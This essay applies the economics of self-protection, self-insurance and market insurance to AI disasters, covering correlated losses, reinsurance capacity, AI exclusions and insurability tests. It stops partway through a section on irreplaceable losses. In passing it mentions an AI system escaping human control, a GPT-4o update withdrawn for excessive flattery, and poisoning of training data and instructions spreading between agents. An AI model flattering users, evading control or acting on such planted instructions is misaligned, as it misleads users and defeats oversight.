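# Self-Protection versus Insurance against AI Catastrophe

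## Three ways to deal with a possible loss

Market insurance, self-insurance and self-protection are three ways to deal with a possible loss. The economists Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker distinguished them in a 1972 article in the *Journal of Political Economy*. Market insurance is a contract in which the buyer pays a premium now and the insurer pays compensation if a stated loss occurs. Self-insurance is spending that makes the loss smaller if it happens. Self-protection, or prevention, is spending that makes the loss less likely. Economists have since applied the distinction to burglary, floods, illness and cyberattacks, and it also fits disasters caused by advanced artificial intelligence.

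Those disasters differ enormously in size. At the smaller end, a flaw in one popular AI model causes losses at many firms in the same week. The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re has warned of simultaneous losses across industries and countries (Bolivar, *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures*). Buying from several AI suppliers may not help much. Researchers from Zurich and the University of St. Gallen warn that losses can spread even where the providers differ (Rosanes, 2026, *Switching AI providers does not make clients' risks independent*). A larger disaster is loss of control, in which an AI system operates outside anyone's control. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), a review to which over 100 experts contributed, covers this risk. According to a summary of the review by ASIS International, an association of security professionals,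 regaining control could be expensive or impossible, and some experts call the scenario implausible while others think it likely enough to worry about. The largest disaster is human extinction. A developer, a firm that relies on AI, an insurer or a government has to choose how to respond to each of these. Budgets are limited, so money paid in premiums can't be spent on testing a model or preparing for its failure.

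### Putting a price on a possible loss

The simplest measure of a risk is the expected loss, which is the probability of the loss times its size. A 1% chance of losing $50,000 is an expected loss of $500. This is also the fair premium for full cover. An insurer that sells 1,000 of these policies at $500 collects $500,000 and can expect about ten claims of $50,000, which would use up all of it. Since this leaves nothing for staff, profit or a bad year, insurers add a margin, called the loading, to the fair premium.

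People pay the loading even though it lowers their average wealth, and economists explain this with expected utility. Utility measures how much a given level of wealth is worth to the person who has it, and expected utility is its average over the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose a person's utility is the square root of their wealth in dollars, and a coin toss will leave them with either $10,000 or nothing. The average outcome is $5,000. The utilities are 100 and 0, so expected utility is 50, which is also the utility of a certain $2,500. This person would therefore swap the gamble for any certain sum above $2,500. Preferring a certain sum to a gamble with the same average value is called risk aversion. It arises because an extra dollar is worth more to someone with little money than to someone with a lot.

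Deaths have no market price, so economists look at what people pay for small cuts in their own risk of dying. Suppose each of 10,000 people would pay $500 to lower their chance of death this year by 1 in 10,000. Together they would pay $5 million to prevent, on average, one death, so the value of a statistical life in that group is $5 million. This figure reflects how much people would pay to reduce small risks, not an amount any of them would accept in exchange for certain death.

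### The Ehrlich–Becker model

Ehrlich and Becker model a person with wealth W who suffers a loss L with probability p. There are two possible states, a good one without the loss and a bad one with it. Each of the three tools changes a different part of the model.

Insurance moves money from the good state to the bad one. The buyer pays a premium in both states and receives a payout only in the bad one. With full cover at the fair premium, wealth is W − pL in either state. The loss is just as likely and just as large, but the insurer bears it.

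Self-insurance means spending money in advance to reduce L, the size of the loss if it comes. Much like an insurance policy, this leaves the person a little poorer in the good state and richer in the bad one.

Self-protection lowers p. Write e for the amount spent on it and p(e) for the probability that remains. Wealth is G = W − e in the good state and B = W − e − L in the bad state, and the person chooses e to make expected utility as high as possible:

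(1 − p(e))U(G) + p(e)U(B)

At the best level of spending, one more dollar must do exactly as much good as harm. That gives the condition

−p′(e)[U(G) − U(B)] = (1 − p)U′(G) + pU′(B)

The term p′(e) is the change in the probability of the loss from spending one more dollar. It is negative because spending lowers the probability, so the minus sign in front makes the left side positive. The left side is the benefit of the last dollar, which is the fall in the probability times how much better off the person is without the loss than with it. The right side is the expected utility the person gives up by spending that dollar. The dollar is gone whether or not the loss occurs, so the right side adds the utility of one more dollar in the good state, U′(G), and in the bad state, U′(B), each weighted by the probability of that state.

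For someone who cares only about the average outcome, the condition simplifies to −p′(e)L = 1, which means spending until the last dollar cuts the expected loss by a dollar. With $1 million at stake, a dollar of prevention is worth spending as long as it lowers the probability of the loss by more than one in a million. In *The economics of self-protection*, a survey of the work that followed the 1972 article, Peter (2024) points out that risk aversion and diminishing returns to prevention do not guarantee that expected utility has a single peak, so a level of spending can satisfy the condition without being the best one.

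Most real measures are easy to classify as self-protection or self-insurance. For cyber risk, Chong (2026), in *Strategic Risk Reduction*, lists firewalls, access controls and phishing training as self-protection, and backups, disaster recovery and incident response as self-insurance. Some measures do both, and the classification of others depends on which event counts as the loss. *Self-protection and self-insurance for general risk models via a BSDE approach* (2025) classes smoke detectors as self-protection and suppression systems as self-insurance. But a smoke detector makes a serious fire less likely without preventing fires from starting, so it is self-protection only if the loss is a serious fire. Anyone using the distinction therefore has to name the loss first. A switch that shuts down a misbehaving AI system is self-protection if the loss is a catastrophe, because it makes one less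 likely, and self-insurance if the loss is a malfunction, because it limits the damage.

### A warehouse that might burn

Suppose an owner has $1.5 million, including a $1 million warehouse, and there is a 2% chance that a fire destroys the warehouse this year. The expected loss is $20,000, which is also the fair premium for full insurance. For $5,000, the owner could instead install sprinklers, which would limit the damage from a fire to $400,000 and cut the expected loss by $12,000, to $8,000. Or the owner could spend $5,000 on new wiring, which would halve the chance of a fire to 1% and cut the expected loss by $10,000.

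| Choice | Cost | Chance of fire | Wealth if no fire | Wealth if fire | Average wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0 | 2% | $1,500,000 | $500,000 | $1,480,000 |
| Full insurance at the fair premium | $20,000 | 2% | $1,480,000 | $1,480,000 | $1,480,000 |
| Sprinklers (self-insurance) | $5,000 | 2% | $1,495,000 | $1,095,000 | $1,487,000 |
| Rewiring (self-protection) | $5,000 | 1% | $1,495,000 | $495,000 | $1,485,000 |

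Insurance adds nothing to average wealth and is valuable only because it makes wealth equal in the two states. An owner with square-root utility would pay up to about $25,250 for full cover, which is $5,250 more than the fair premium. Sprinklers raise average wealth and also narrow the gap between the states from $1 million to $400,000.

Rewiring raises the owner's average wealth but does not narrow the gap between their wealth with and without a fire. If the fire comes anyway, the owner has $495,000, which is $5,000 less than an owner who did nothing. Ehrlich and Becker saw this as the basic difference between the tools, writing that self-protection "does not redistribute income" (quoted in Peter). The owner pays for self-protection whether or not there is a fire, and gets none of that money back if there is one. *The Problem of the Uninsured* (Ehrlich and Yin, 2012) shows that, for a risk-averse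 person, the last dollar spent on self-protection has to cut the expected loss by more than the last dollar spent on self-insurance, because self-insurance also narrows the gap. For the same reason, greater risk aversion does not always mean more spending on self-protection.

Each measure also makes the other less valuable. Once the sprinklers are in, a fire costs only $400,000, so halving its probability saves $4,000 and the $5,000 rewiring is no longer worth its cost. Ehrlich and Yin prove more generally that, for a given amount of market insurance, more self-protection goes with less self-insurance. Shared costs can make both measures worthwhile. If one contractor can do both jobs while the walls are open, for $8,000 in total, the rewiring adds only $3,000 and is worth having. Chong makes the same point about computer security, where a single upgrade can make prevention and recovery cheaper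 to carry out together, but with a fixed budget and a small staff, spending more on one leaves less for the other.

Chong studies the case in which no market insurance is available, where the best choice can depend on how the owner measures risk. Many firms use Value-at-Risk, a threshold that losses have, say, a 99% chance of not exceeding. At a 2% chance of fire, the warehouse's Value-at-Risk is $1 million. Rewiring lowers the chance to 1% and the Value-at-Risk to zero, although a $1 million fire remains possible. Tail Value-at-Risk instead averages the losses in the worst 1% of cases. Rewiring doesn't reduce this figure, because the worst 1% of cases are still all $1 million fires, but sprinklers cut it to $400,000. Chong proves that under Value-at-Risk the best plan never needs to combine prevention with damage limitation. It is either to do nothing, to prevent just enough to get under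 the threshold, or only to limit the damage. Under Tail Value-at-Risk, a mixture can be best. A firm that manages AI risk by a threshold could therefore push the probability of a disaster just below the cut-off and then stop preparing for it.

*National self-insurance and self-protection against adversity* applies the distinction to countries that pursue their own security when no market insurance exists.

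In one extension that Peter describes, utility depends on health as well as wealth, and the bad state reduces both. The condition for e still involves a trade-off between a lower chance of the bad state and less money in every state. But a payout no longer restores the person to where they were, because it can replace the lost money but not the lost health.

### How insurance changes the case for the other two

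The 1972 article is best known for two results about how the tools interact. One is that market insurance and self-insurance are substitutes. When insurance becomes more expensive, people buy less of it and spend more on making the loss smaller. This is because both leave the buyer with more money if the loss happens, and a sensible buyer gets that money from the cheaper source.

The warehouse example illustrates this if we price each measure per $1,000 it saves or pays out in a fire. The sprinklers cost $5,000 and reduce the damage by $600,000, or about $8 per $1,000. Fair insurance costs $20 per $1,000. The owner should therefore install the sprinklers and insure the remaining $400,000 for $8,000. Fire doors would cut the damage by a further $200,000 for $4,300, or $21.50 per $1,000. Insurance is slightly cheaper, so the owner buys it and skips the doors. If the insurer adds a 25% loading,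 insurance costs $25 per $1,000 and the doors become the better buy. An owner with square-root utility would then fit the doors and buy no insurance.

*Self-protection and insurance demand with convex premium principles* (Li, Wang and Zhang, 2024) cites a laboratory experiment by Pannequin and colleagues in which subjects substituted one for the other, but less than the theory implies.

Less intuitively, market insurance and self-protection can be complements, so that insurance leads people to take more care and a more expensive policy leads them to take less. Ehrlich and Becker identified two opposing effects, which the blog Healthcare Economist explains. Prevention is worthwhile because of the gap in utility between the good state and the bad one, U(G) − U(B). Insurance narrows this gap, and full cover reduces it to zero. But if the insurer charges careful customers a lower premium, prevention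 earns them a saving that the uninsured cannot get.

If the owner in the rewiring example has full cover at the fair premium and the insurer cannot see the wiring, the premium stays at $20,000 whatever the owner does. Rewiring would cost the owner $5,000 and bring no benefit, so the owner leaves the old wires in place. This weaker incentive to be careful when someone else bears the loss is called moral hazard. If the insurer inspects the building and sets the premium to match the risk, rewiring lowers the premium to $10,000 and leaves the owner $5,000 better off after paying for the work.

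In this second case, insurance preserves the incentive to rewire but does not strengthen it. An uninsured owner with square-root utility would pay up to about $12,600 for the same work, while the insured owner would pay up to $10,000. Insurance increases prevention only when the loss is fairly likely. For example, a derelict warehouse might have a 60% chance of burning, which $95,000 of repairs would reduce to 50%. An insured owner would make the repairs because they save $100,000 in premium. An uninsured owner would pay no more than about $89,500, because there is an even chance that the warehouse will burn anyway, leaving the owner to bear the cost of the repairs when each dollar matters most. So insurance can increase prevention, but for rare losses, even a fair insurer who observes everything will usually leave a risk-averse customer somewhat less willing to pay for prevention than they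 would be without insurance.

In both cases, the insurer can see the care taken. Li and colleagues also find that this matters, using a model in which buyers minimize a measure of risk instead of maximizing expected utility, and the premium may rise more than in proportion to the loss. Insurance and self-protection are complements in their model when the insurer observes the buyer's effort and substitutes when it does not. Insurers observe effort more often in some trades than in others. The Concise Encyclopedia of Economics notes that a fire insurer may grant cover only after a check of the alarm and sprinkler system. Ehrlich and Yin think American health insurers are rather unlikely to reward care, because they typically set one price for a whole community. An insurer of AI developers would need to check their precautions, much as a fire insurer checks a building's.

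### Two meanings of "self-insurance"

Businesses usually use "self-insurance" in a different sense, to mean setting money aside to pay for their own losses. AI companies use the word this way. Dey (2025), in a Reuters story based on reporting by the *Financial Times*, writes that OpenAI had considered "self-insurance" against multibillion-dollar lawsuits. The plan was to set aside investors' money, possibly in a captive, an insurance company that a firm sets up to cover its own risks. OpenAI had bought outside cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, though one person familiar with the matter said the true figure was much lower. Anthropic was reportedly using some of its own funds to help pay a $1.5 billion copyright settlement. EconoFact also calls the practice "self-insuring".

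A reserve of this kind does not reduce the loss. The same people suffer the harm and the court awards the same damages, but the company has cash set aside to pay them. This is more accurately called retaining the risk. The reserve also takes time to build. If the warehouse owner puts the $20,000 premium into a fire fund every year instead of paying an insurer, the fund needs 50 years to reach $1 million, ignoring interest. If the warehouse burns down in the third year, the fund holds only $60,000.

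The academic literature sometimes mixes the two senses too. Ehrlich and Yin count both medical savings accounts and early detection of disease as self-insurance, although only early detection makes an illness less severe. "Prevention" is also ambiguous. *Prevention and Precaution* (Courbage, Peter and colleagues, 2025) uses it for both self-protection and self-insurance, whereas in ordinary speech preventing a fire means that there is no fire. When an AI company reports that it self-insures or spends heavily on prevention, a reader has to find out whether the money lowers the probability of harm, makes the harm less severe, or is set aside to pay for it.

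## Testing whether insurers could pay for an AI disaster

In the Ehrlich–Becker model, the insurer pays whenever a loss occurs. That is a safe assumption for warehouse fires, since few of an insurer's customers will have one in the same week. But an AI failure could affect thousands of customers at once. Whether the insurer can then pay depends on its capacity, the amount that it and its backers can pay out and stay solvent.

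### How pooling works and where it stops

An insurer with a single customer takes on that customer's risk without reducing it. With 10,000 customers who own warehouses in different towns, it can predict the year's claims quite closely, because only a few warehouses burn and the average loss per policy ends up near the expected loss. Insurers call this pooling.

How well it works depends on the correlation between the losses. Correlation is 0 when one customer's loss is unrelated to another's, and 1 when either all of them lose or none do. Variance, which measures how widely a loss spreads around its average, also matters. Its square root, the standard deviation, expresses the same spread in dollars.

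Suppose an insurer sells n identical policies, each with variance σ², and the correlation between any two is ρ. The variance of the total loss has n terms of size σ², one for each policy, and n(n − 1) terms of size ρσ², one for each ordered pair. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average loss per policy:

σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

As the insurer sells more policies, the second term in the brackets shrinks towards zero but the first stays the same, so the variance never falls below ρσ².

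For example, if each policy covers a 1% chance of losing $1 billion, the expected loss per policy is $10 million and the standard deviation is about $99.5 million. The table shows the standard deviation of the average loss.

| Correlation | 100 policies | 10,000 policies | 1 million policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $9.9 million | $1.0 million | $0.1 million |
| 0.01 | $14.0 million | $10.0 million | $10.0 million |
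| 0.1 | $32.8 million | $31.5 million | $31.5 million |
| 1 | $99.5 million | $99.5 million | $99.5 million |

At a correlation of 0.1, growing from 10,000 policies to a million lowers the standard deviation by only about $14,000.

A wider spread makes insurance more expensive because the insurer has to hold capital for bad years, and the investors who supply it want a return. If the 10,000 losses are independent, the insurer can expect about 100 claims a year, and more than 140 less than once in 10,000 years. To pay 140 claims, it needs $14 million per policy, of which $4 million is capital beyond the expected claims. If investors want a return of 8% a year, that capital costs $320,000 a year, so the premium is about $10.3 million.

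If the correlation is 1, either no policies produce claims or all 10,000 do. The insurer must hold the full $1 billion for each policy, which costs about $80 million a year and raises the premium to nearly $90 million. A firm worth $1.5 billion with square-root utility would pay no more than about $12.7 million for this cover, so it would not buy the policy. Pooling also no longer helps, because each firm could hold its own $1 billion reserve at the same cost.

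Losses in the worst years can be enormous even when the average correlation between policyholders' losses is only 0.1. Suppose just under a third of policyholders rely on one system that fails in one year in 100 and causes a loss at all of them, while everyone else's losses are independent. Each policyholder still has a 1% chance of a loss, and the average correlation is 0.1. When the system fails, about 3,200 firms claim a total of $3.2 trillion. The correlation would also be about 0.1 if the shared event happened once in 1,000 years but hit all 10,000 firms, for a total of $10 trillion. An insurer therefore cannot work out how much capital to hold from the correlation alone.

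### Trading a loss leaves the total unchanged

An insurer with too many correlated policies can buy cover from a reinsurer, a company that insures insurers. The reinsurer can pass some of the risk to investors, and a state can promise to pay whatever is left. In 1962 the Norwegian economist Karl Borch worked out the most that such trades can achieve.

Suppose two firms have $100 million each, and each may lose $40 million. They agree to share losses equally. If one of them suffers the loss, both end up with $80 million. If both suffer it, both end up with $60 million, and no contract between them could change that. Borch showed that once any number of traders have made every trade that benefits both sides, each trader's wealth depends only on the group's total wealth. Economists call this the mutuality principle.

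The reason is that firms trade according to how much they value an extra dollar in good and bad years. Suppose a dollar in a bad year is worth three dollars in a good year to one firm and only two to another. The second firm can promise the first a dollar in bad years for $2.50 in good ones, and both gain. Such trades continue until both firms value bad-year dollars at the same rate. A fall in the group's total then makes every firm poorer, and the firms that mind risk least take the largest share of the loss.

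Trade therefore removes individual risk, but someone still has to bear the total risk. A hurricane in Florida destroys a small part of the world's wealth, so a reinsurer in Zurich and a pension fund in Tokyo can share the cost at a modest price. If an AI disaster damages Florida, Zurich and Tokyo in the same month, the reinsurer and the pension fund have losses of their own.

Capital markets are much larger than the reinsurance industry, but the same limit applies to them. Investors accept hurricane risk partly because hurricanes rarely move share prices, so the return does not depend on the rest of their portfolio. A worldwide AI disaster would also lower the value of that portfolio. Investors would have to pay out when they were already poorer, so they would charge far more to take on the risk.

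A state has an advantage over an insurer because it can tax after a disaster instead of holding capital beforehand, and it can borrow from countries that have not suffered the loss. Borrowing abroad works for one country or several, but if every government borrows at once, the lenders have suffered the disaster too, and they can't spend the money they lend. The world can run down its stocks and put off investment for a while, but it cannot borrow food or machinery from the future. Governments could still move money from the people who lost least to those who lost most, which would be valuable but would not reduce the total loss.

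### When the insurer fails too

The value of an insurance policy depends on the chance that the insurer is solvent when the buyer makes a claim, though buyers tend to treat the policy as certain to pay.

The firm in the earlier example has a 1% chance of losing $1 billion. Suppose half of this chance comes from ordinary mishaps and half from a shared event that strikes all the insurer's customers together. The insurer pays ordinary claims in full, but the shared event bankrupts it and customers recover only 10% of their losses. The expected payout is then $5.5 million, so a customer who paid the $10 million fair premium for full cover has paid almost twice what the policy is worth. Yet the insurer fails in only one year in 200, which is the level of safety that European Union capital rules require. But the buyer needs to know how likely the insurer is to fail in a year when the buyer has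 a claim.

If the insurer pays nothing, the customer loses the premium as well as the $1 billion, and is worse off than without insurance. Spending on self-protection also leaves the customer with less money if the loss happens, but it makes the loss less likely. The economists Neil Doherty and Harris Schlesinger showed in 1990 that when an insurer might default in this way, a person may not want full cover even at a fair premium, and more risk-averse people do not always buy more cover.

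The American insurer AIG nearly failed in this way in 2008. It had promised to compensate banks and other investors for losses on mortgage-backed securities, and when house prices fell across the country, many of the claims arrived together. The US government was outside the event and had good enough credit to commit about $182 billion to keep AIG going.

Insurers also invest the money they hold, and an AI disaster could lower the value of those investments. An insurer might have $20 billion in shares and bonds and owe $15 billion on policies it has already sold, leaving $5 billion for unexpected claims. If the disaster cuts the value of its investments by 20%, it loses $4 billion and has only $1 billion left to pay AI claims.

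A smaller disaster could cause a fall on that scale. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report written partly by insurers and staff of AI companies, describes a worst case in which about $100 billion of direct damage costs the United States several trillion dollars of output over five years. In this scenario, investors pull out of AI, businesses stop adopting it and insurers suddenly withdraw cover. The output loss is a rough figure for an event with no precedent, but the report points to a similar mechanism in the months after the attacks of September 11, 2001, when the collapse of terrorism insurance froze large construction projects and grounded airlines until governments stepped in.

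### What AI policyholders have in common

Most firms that use AI build on a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that another company trained. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supply the models for over 80% of deployments, according to Trout and colleagues. Three cloud companies provide roughly 60% of the computing, storage and networking that AI agents run on, so firms that use different models may still share a data centre.

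The pooling formula can account for this concentration. Suppose three providers have equal market shares, and two customers' losses have a correlation of 0.3 if they share a provider and zero otherwise. A third of customer pairs share a provider, so the average correlation is 0.1 and the standard deviation in the earlier example is $31.5 million. With thirty equal providers, the average correlation would be 0.01 and the standard deviation would fall to $10 million, so competition among model providers would make AI easier to insure.

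Adding providers helps only with failures that stay within one provider, such as OpenAI's 2025 update to GPT-4o, which made the model so flattering that the company withdrew the update a week later. But researchers have shown that attackers can poison data that many developers train on, or write instructions that spread from one AI agent to another. If such weaknesses create a correlation of 0.05 between customers of different providers, the standard deviation stays above $22 million however many providers there are. The researchers from Zurich and St. Gallen warned against relying on a change of supplier because of this sort of spread.

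Some shared causes of loss don't involve a flaw in any model. A single court ruling could widen the liability of every company that uses AI. Unexpected changes in legal doctrine helped bring parts of the American liability insurance market close to collapse in the 1980s. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit unknown vulnerabilities in every major operating system and browser. Even when such a model works as designed, it makes cyberattacks more likely, including against firms that don't use AI. An insurer therefore can't avoid correlated losses by adding customers that don't use AI.

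The correlation may be lower than this suggests. Trout and colleagues note that each provider runs several families of models that fail in different ways, and that most application developers keep a backup with another provider. Developers also patch flaws quickly. Attacks that would work across the whole technology have so far appeared only in research demonstrations, and none has caused a major loss. Varied models, backups and fast patching protect well against an accident at one provider, but less well against a shared legal change or an attack that also works on the backup. With no large loss on record, nobody can estimate the correlation from past claims.

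Pooling can fail for independent losses too, if the largest ones are big enough. For a given expected loss, an insurer needs more capital when losses vary more. In the extreme case, a single claim can exceed the premiums collected from all other customers, and each new policy adds exposure to disaster faster than it adds premium. Trout and colleagues see signs that AI losses are moving in this direction. They estimate from noisy data that harmful incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% between 2023 and 2025, while the worst incidents grew from an invented refund policy at an airline to lawsuits over deaths.

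### How much money there is

Beinsure's *Record Global Reinsurance Capital Turns Capital into Growth Ahead of 2027* (2026) puts global reinsurance capital at a record $800 billion. Evans's *Alternative / ILS capital rises to $141bn, drives reinsurance market growth* (2026) reports that the broker Aon counted $790 billion at the end of March, also a record. Counts vary with the date and the method, and Intelligent Insurer's *Reinsurance capital set to hit record $705bn* cites a lower estimate from the rating agency AM Best. Outside investors supply a growing part of the total. Their non-life reinsurance capital reached $147 billion in mid-2026, according to Gallagher Re figures in Gallin's *Alternative capital rose 9% in H1'26 to record $147bn* (2026).

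The companies that sell policies directly also have capital, more than $1 trillion among American property and casualty insurers alone. But none of it is set aside for an AI disaster. The same capital backs policies on hurricanes, earthquakes and car accidents, and an insurer that spent it all on AI claims could not pay claims on those policies.

| Amount | Size | Compared with $800 billion of reinsurance capital |
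|---|---|---|
| Largest cover per customer from specialist AI insurers | $50 million | 1/16,000 |
| OpenAI's reported cover for new AI risks | up to $300 million | about 1/2,700 |
| Insurers' payments for Hurricane Katrina, in today's money | about $100 billion | 1/8 |
| US losses from the September 11 attacks, insured or not | about $150 billion | about 1/5 |
| US losses from COVID-19, insured or not | about $20 trillion | 25 times |
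| World output in one year | roughly $120 trillion | 150 times |

Hurricane Katrina in 2005 is usually counted as the most expensive single event insurers have ever paid for. They absorbed the loss, and would probably absorb an AI failure of the same size if it did not disrupt financial markets. COVID-19 is a better guide to a worldwide disaster. US losses from the pandemic come to 25 times all the reinsurance capital in the world, and that capital equals only about two and a half days of world output. The table's figures for those losses and for September 11 come from Trout and colleagues.

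The same authors put the practical limit well below the industry's total capital. They expect private insurers to offer some cover for AI catastrophes that cause up to $50 billion in losses and virtually none for larger ones, such as an engineered epidemic or a loss of control. Above that level, they look to governments, industry mutuals and catastrophe bonds for cover.

### The market in 2026

Insurers already carry a good deal of AI risk that they didn't choose to take on. Most cyber, professional and general liability policies predate businesses' widespread use of generative AI and neither include nor exclude it, which the industry calls silent cover. Trout and colleagues write that, as of March 2026, silent cover accounted for over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents and that no one had priced it. Insurers don't know how many of their customers depend on the same model, so they don't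 know how many claims one failure would bring.

In 2025 insurers began preparing to remove the risk from these policies. The Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, has produced three exclusions for generative AI (Jergler, 2026, *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*). One removes coverage for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury from general liability policies. Another removes coverage only for personal and advertising injury, which includes defamation. The third applies to injury and damage from a company's products and completed work.

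More than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, according to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. State regulators had approved more than 80% of such requests by April. The wording can be very broad. For example, W.R. Berkley proposed to exclude any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a customer would lose cover if a plaintiff merely mentioned AI.

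Insurers with permission to exclude AI may not use it. AIG, for example, has permission but says it has no current plans to exclude AI. Alana McMullin, a lawyer whom Jergler interviewed, thinks the filings are probably a prelude to exclusions, but expects the extent of the exclusions to become clear only as policies come up for renewal. The 80% therefore doesn't measure the share of American businesses that have lost cover.

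The developers of the largest models have a harder time finding insurance than the firms that use them. On October 26, 2026, Anthropic published the filing required before it could sell shares to the public. In it, the company warned that "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" might lack the capacity to pay for a catastrophic AI incident (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). The industry might also lack the expertise, according to *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (EconoTimes, 2026). Anthropic also told investors that its existing policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" (Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*).

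A company selling shares has a strong reason to list dangers, because investors can sue over one that it left out. The warning is therefore weak evidence about how likely a catastrophe is. It is more credible as a statement about insurance capacity, since Anthropic buys insurance and the figures above support it. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, noted that the company has also promised some parties uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover their losses without limit. If one failure of Claude triggered many of these promises together, Anthropic might be unable to pay them all, just as an overstretched insurer might be unable to pay its customers.

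Insurers and CSIS explain the retreat differently. Insurers say they cannot price the risk and fear that the claims would come all at once. EconoFact reports that they lack reliable data for predicting large AI losses. Kevin Kalinich of Aon told the *Financial Times* that the industry cannot afford a mistake by an AI provider that turns into 1,000 or 10,000 losses. On this account, excluding AI risk is ordinary caution, and perhaps a first step toward separate cover. Insurers removed cyber risk from their general policies and later sold separate cover for it, which Semafor sees as a roadmap for AI. Trout and colleagues likewise call the exclusions a healthy correction, though one that leaves businesses without the cover they need.

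CSIS accepts that each insurer is acting sensibly but thinks the combined effect is harmful. It says insurance has become the most important regulator of AI use in the United States, because many businesses cannot do what they cannot insure, and insurers are restricting that use by withdrawing coverage. It applies nine tests of insurability that the actuary Baruch Berliner set out in 1982 and finds that generative AI fails three outright. It consistently names two of these, the maximum possible loss and the insurer's lack of information about the customer, but gives the third as loss frequency in one place and average loss in another. It considers the lack of information the most fundamental failure and argues that all the others would be easier to fix if insurers could check how their customers use AI.

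If the main obstacle is a lack of information, audits and a shared record of incidents should bring insurers back. If the main obstacle is that many customers could suffer losses at once, an insurer could inspect every customer thoroughly and still be unable to pay them all. In the specialist market, some insurers examine a customer's AI system or how the customer manages it, but cover still stops at $25 million to $50 million per customer. Small limits are normal for a new product, so this evidence isn't conclusive, but it suggests that better information alone will not produce cover in the billions.

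An insurer that knew which model each customer used could limit correlated losses by no longer selling cover once too many customers relied on the same one. CSIS is probably right that better information would bring back cover for losses at individual firms. But the insurers' explanation is stronger for a failure that spreads through a widely used model, and CSIS itself compares such failures to terrorism and pandemics, for which private insurers have needed state help.

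The cyber precedent is also less reassuring than it seems. The market took about 20 years to mature, and CSIS argues that a breach at one company usually stays there, whereas a defect in a foundation model could reach every company that uses it. But cyber failures can also hit many companies at once. In 2024 a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike disabled computers around the world within hours. Cyber insurers survived that outage, which shows that they can withstand a shared failure of moderate size.

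### Four questions for the first test

A loss passes the first test if somebody could be counted on to pay for it. The following questions establish whether that is so.

1. Are the losses independent? Ask which models, cloud companies and legal rules the policyholders share, and how many of them would claim if one of these failed.
2. Can anyone measure the probability? If estimates for a $1 billion loss run from 0.1% to 5%, the fair premium lies anywhere between $1 million and $50 million. Long records are helpful but not essential. Trout and colleagues note that insurers priced nuclear accidents remarkably well in the 1970s with very little data.
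3. Is the size bounded? A limit on each policy is not enough. An insurer with 400 customers on one model, each covered for $50 million, could owe $20 billion for a single flaw. It also needs a limit on its total payments for one event.
4. Is there a payer outside the event? Follow the promise from the insurer to its reinsurers, their investors and the state, and ask how each would fare in the disaster it is supposed to pay for.

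Insurers can often change the answers to the first three questions from "no" to "yes" by capping payouts or excluding failures at the model provider. The buyer is then insured against small AI losses but still bears the large ones. No change to the contract can make the fourth answer "yes" for a worldwide loss. The table applies the questions to three cases, without considering whether anyone would survive to make a claim.

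| Question | One firm's chatbot gives bad advice | A flaw in a popular model hits thousands of firms | Loss of control causes damage worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent? | Mostly | No | No |
| Measurable probability? | Roughly, from similar claims | Poorly, with no large case on record | No, as experts disagree on whether it is plausible |
| Bounded size? | Yes, by the policy limit | Only if the insurer caps its total for the event | No |
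| Payer outside the event? | Yes | Yes, privately up to perhaps $50 billion and then a state | No |

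## Testing whether a payout would help anyone

Suppose an insurer on Mars had unlimited money and always paid its claims. No disaster on Earth could bankrupt it, so it would pass the first test even for a worldwide loss. But if AI killed everyone, the insurer couldn't help its customers, because nobody would be alive to receive the money. Levine (2025) made a similar point about lawsuits in *AI Insurance Is Expensive*: if AI wipes out humanity, nobody is left to sue, so nobody pays.

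A loss therefore has to pass a second test, which is whether a payout would help anyone. The economists Philip Cook and Daniel Graham developed the theory behind this test in the 1970s, with the loss of family pets and spouses in mind.

### Insuring what money cannot replace

A $1 million payout fully compensates the owner of a burnt warehouse. *The Demand for Insurance and Protection* (Cook and Graham, 1977) extends the Ehrlich–Becker model to the loss of things money can't replace, such as family snapshots, good health or the life of a child. Losing one of these can change how much a person benefits from the same amount of money, so the model needs two utility functions, U₁ for a person who still has the irreplaceable thing and U₀ for the same person without it.

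As before, p is the probability of the loss, and G and B are wealth in the good and bad states. At a fair price, giving up a dollar in the good state buys (1 − p)/p dollars in the bad state, which is $99 if p is 1%. The expected cost of that trade is (1 − p)U₁′(G). The expected benefit is p × (1 − p)/p × U₀′(B), or (1 − p)U₀′(B). A sensible buyer keeps trading until the two are equal:

U₀′(B) = U₁′(G)

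Fair insurance thus makes an extra dollar equally useful in the two states. It equalises wellbeing only in special cases such as the warehouse, where the same utility function applies in both states, so an extra dollar is equally useful only if wealth is equal.

Suppose a person has $400,000 when healthy and faces a 1% chance of an illness that would cost them $300,000 in earnings, leaving $100,000. The illness would also stop them enjoying much of what they used to buy. Their utility is the square root of wealth when healthy and k times the square root of wealth when ill. The condition above then becomes B = k²G, so the best payout depends heavily on k.

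| k (usefulness of a dollar in illness, relative to health at the same wealth) | Best payout at a fair price |
|---|---|
| 1 | $300,000 |
| 0.8 | about $157,000 |
| 0.5 | $0 |
| 0.2 | about −$85,000 |
| 0 | about −$101,000 |

When k is 1, the illness is a purely financial loss and the person insures all of it. When k is 0.5, they buy no insurance, although the illness costs them three-quarters of their wealth and halves the benefit they get from the rest. A negative payout means the person sells cover instead of buying it. In the last row, they collect a premium of about $1,010 and agree to hand over everything they have if they fall ill, because money would then be no use to them.

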